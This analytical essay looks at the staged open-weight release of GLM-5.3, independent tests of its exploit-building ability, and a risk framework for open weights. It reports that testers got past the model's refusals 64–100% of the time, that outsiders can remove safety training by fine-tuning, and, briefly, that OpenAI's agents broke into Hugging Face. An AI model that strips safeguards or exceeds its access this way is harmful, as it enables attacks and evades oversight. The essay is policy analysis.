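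The time limits on ExploitGym also differ from clock time, because Z.ai rescaled each model's running time by its usual speed, 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. noze interprets this as giving the models equal token budgets. Z.ai's note could also mean that it divided the number of tokens a model produced by the model's usual speed. In that case, a two-hour limit would allow GLM-5.3 about 828,000 tokens and Kimi K3 about 288,000, and some of GLM-5.3's lead over K3 (105 tasks to 36) would come from faster servers.

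### Independent tests

Four outside groups have since tested the model, and their results broadly support Z.ai's claims about its abilities.

CAISI's assessment, published on 17 September, found that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In October, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated the cyber lag of open-weight models in general at six to seven months, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI vulnerability research.

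Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, judged that the model could build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview can. GLM-5.3 did so in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench (12.2%), against 56 (13.7%) for Mythos Preview, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. The difference of 1.5 percentage points has a standard error of about 2.3 points even if all attempts were independent, so it could be due to chance. Kimi K3 built no complete exploits in the institutes' test two months earlier.

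Anthropic sells a competing product and keeps its own strongest cyber models restricted, so it benefits when an unrestricted rival looks dangerous. But it also had to concede that a freely downloadable model had nearly matched one it once called too powerful to release. Other tests also found strong cyberattack capabilities. Irregular, the security company that had tested K3, reported in October that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model was more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). That fits Z.ai's claim of a rise from 24.4% to 54.4%.

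| Evaluator | Published | Lag from launch (14 August) | Lag from weights (28 August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 17 September | 34 days | 20 days |
| Anthropic | 29 September | 46 days | 32 days |
| Irregular | Late October | About 10 weeks | About 8 weeks |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | 30 October | 77 days | 63 days |

The staged release only slightly shortened the gap between the release of the weights and CAISI's results. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after that model's weights came out, and took 20 days for GLM-5.3. CAISI's evaluators could have subscribed to the coding plan during the delay, but neither they nor any of the other three groups is known to have been among Z.ai's partners.

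### The partners

Z.ai's public statements describe its launch partners as a group and omit most of the important details about them. The closest thing to a list is for a related project to find real vulnerabilities in widely used software. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) names researchers from Tsinghua University and Nankai University, along with security firms including Qi An Xin, Venustech, Tencent's Xuanwu Lab and DarkNavy. Some of them may also have been launch partners, but the article doesn't identify them as such.

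Academics therefore worked with an unreleased Z.ai model, or at least with the company's models around the time of the launch. They used them to look for bugs, not to evaluate dangerous capabilities. A bug hunt shows what a model can do for skilled people who are trying to help, but not how often it refuses an attacker, how easily someone could remove its refusals, or how much more capable further training would make it. Tsinghua also isn't fully independent of Z.ai, which grew out of technology developed there.

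This work produced a published ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. Z.ai rated 1,097 of the vulnerabilities as medium to high severity. Only 53 were public when GLM-5.3 launched, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*, and the rest remained under embargo while Z.ai told the affected projects. Such embargoes are normal, and software makers commonly get about 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it. The wait for GLM-5.3's weights looks short by comparison, because within two weeks of the launch anyone could download a model of the kind that had found these flaws.

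Anthropic gave some defenders much longer. The GLM-5.3 weights came out 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos, and the selected organisations with access to Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Defenders without access got only Z.ai's two weeks, which may have mattered more to them.

### What two weeks could change

The period from 14 to 28 August had ten working days, half the time that the EU's code treats as appropriate for most evaluations. That was enough for a prepared team, since UK AISI and CAISI had tested Kimi K3 in seven days without any help from its developer. With the weights, a team could also have made a version that doesn't refuse and run the standard cyber tests on it. But the phrase "controlled environments" suggests that Z.ai kept the weights on its own servers, and the company hasn't said whether any partner could fine-tune the model.

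Z.ai told Reuters that it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Only the training affects the weights, so someone who downloads the model gets neither the screening nor the monitoring.

It isn't clear whether the hardening changed the published weights. The *GLM-5.3* card includes no outside safety test and doesn't describe what Z.ai altered during the delay. Its cyber scores are identical to those of 14 August, so either the changes had no effect on ability or Z.ai didn't rerun the tests on the final version. If Z.ai made significant changes, the scores describe an earlier checkpoint.

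Later tests found little sign that the safeguards were durable. Fasano and colleagues got past them between 64% and 100% of the time, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Irregular's testers met no refusals on offensive tasks, though some of their prompts may have looked like authorised security work, which Z.ai wanted the model to help with. The version before hardening might also have been worse. But CAISI had reported in July that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with exploit development, so Z.ai had a public description of the problem more than a month before the launch.

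The company kept one control after publication. The licence requires hosting businesses with revenue above $10 billion in any 12 months to pass a security review by Z.ai before they use the model commercially. That could give Z.ai some influence over how the biggest American cloud companies offer GLM-5.3. The requirement doesn't affect small hosting companies, and an attacker would ignore it. It also doesn't cover GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version under an ordinary open-source licence, which by 2 September had almost five times as many downloads as GLM-5.3.

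Outsiders can at least examine GLM-5.3 more easily than Kimi K3. At four bits per parameter, its 753 billion parameters take up about 377 gigabytes, so a group like Fudan's could run it on a server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs.

### The framework of November 2026

Three months after the release, Concordia AI and Z.ai published their Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework. Tse and colleagues start from the fact that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back. They build on the framework that Concordia wrote with Shanghai AI Laboratory. That framework's yellow-zone measures, such as checking users' identities and filtering an API, assume that the developer still controls access.

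Their central rule is that developers should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced outsider could make of it, not by how it behaves on release day. Their first reason is that safety training is the only safeguard built into the weights, and outsiders can undo it with little effort. The second is that only one professional team needs to remove the safeguards, since people with no special skill can download the modified model once the team uploads it. An open model should therefore count as dangerous at a lower level of measured ability than a closed one.

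GLM-5.3 is a good example of this, since a test of GLM-5.2 as released would have missed what more post-training brought out. Few outsiders have Z.ai's computing power, but under the framework, developers should also consider actors with a developer's resources.

Ordinary tests can't measure this, because they show only how the model responds to prompts. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend full-access audits before release, in which the auditors get the weights and the model's internal states. The auditors should simulate tampering, for example by training the model further for a harmful purpose, and then measure what it can do. OpenAI researchers did something similar with an open-weight model in 2025, tuning it for biological and cyber misuse and comparing it with other models. Tse and colleagues say that such simulations give an upper bound on the danger. That seems too strong, since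 another team may train the model better, but the simulations do give a higher and more useful lower bound than ordinary tests.

The framework sorts releases into three zones:

| Zone | Condition | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even after someone modifies the model | Full publication of weights |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with extra measures before release | Staged or restricted release, such as access for vetted researchers or an API while the developer evaluates the weights |
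| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspended or postponed until re-evaluation |

If a developer moves a model to the red zone after publishing it, only the wider ecosystem, such as the platforms that host copies, can respond. Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, which belongs to the yellow zone, but they don't give a risk assessment for the model.

The framework is less firm about which releases need audits. In one passage, full-access audits and worst-case tests are necessary for open-weight release. In another, scrutiny depends on how the model compares with closed ones. Only releases that exceed the closed frontier need third-party audits, while those at the frontier need standardised tests and those well below it need lighter checks. Chinese open models have been four to eight months behind in most comparisons, so a developer could use the second passage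 to avoid outside audits almost indefinitely.

Comparing an open model with the closed frontier can also understate its effect. A criminal can't simply buy Mythos Preview or the unfiltered version of GPT-6 Astra, so an open model that merely equals them may add a great deal to what that person can do, even if its developer considers it "at parity."

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their analysis because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That is debatable for self-replication, because an agent running on downloaded weights already has access to the files it would need to copy.

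*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) makes the same argument about irreversibility. It also raises the question of how anyone can decide that a release is too risky if evaluations are better at detecting danger than at showing that a model is safe. Full access reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### Is this Chinese pre-deployment access?

Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab "publicly justifying a delayed open release" on safety grounds. He thought the delay showed that Chinese risk management for open weights was becoming more sophisticated. Wagner isn't a neutral observer, because Concordia AI published the framework with Z.ai three months later and he gave feedback on it.

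His claim is also narrower than it may sound. Moonshot had sold access to Kimi K3 for up to eleven days before its weights were due, and Z.ai's delay was about as long, so only Z.ai's stated reason was new. A public reason matters because others can ask why the next model doesn't get the same treatment. The delay also marked a change for Z.ai, which had told the Future of Life Institute for the institute's July edition that it commissioned no outside testing before release. The framework turns a single decision into a procedure that other developers can copy. It also recommends new tests whenever post-training changes materially, as it did between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

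There is also a serious argument for Z.ai's overall approach. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, guardrails stopped American models from helping with the investigation, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead. A short delay followed by open release gives such defenders a tool they control. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the result as temporary guardrails, in contrast with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable cyber models.

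However, the GLM-5.3 release gave outside evaluators far more limited pre-deployment access than OpenAI gives UK AISI. Z.ai chose the partners and has published no outside report on the model's safety. Nobody outside the company can tell whether a partner found something serious, or whether a bad result could have delayed the weights longer. The company announced the length of the delay before the tests began, and it met that deadline. Neither Chinese law nor the voluntary framework obliges Z.ai to repeat the exercise.

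Other Chinese developers haven't clearly followed. Moonshot again planned a gap between announcing a model, K3.1 Pro, and publishing its weights, but the gap alone doesn't mean anyone used the time for safety tests. DeepSeek went further than Z.ai in one respect by commissioning Concordia AI to assess V4 Pro and giving up any say over the findings, but the assessment came too late to affect the release.
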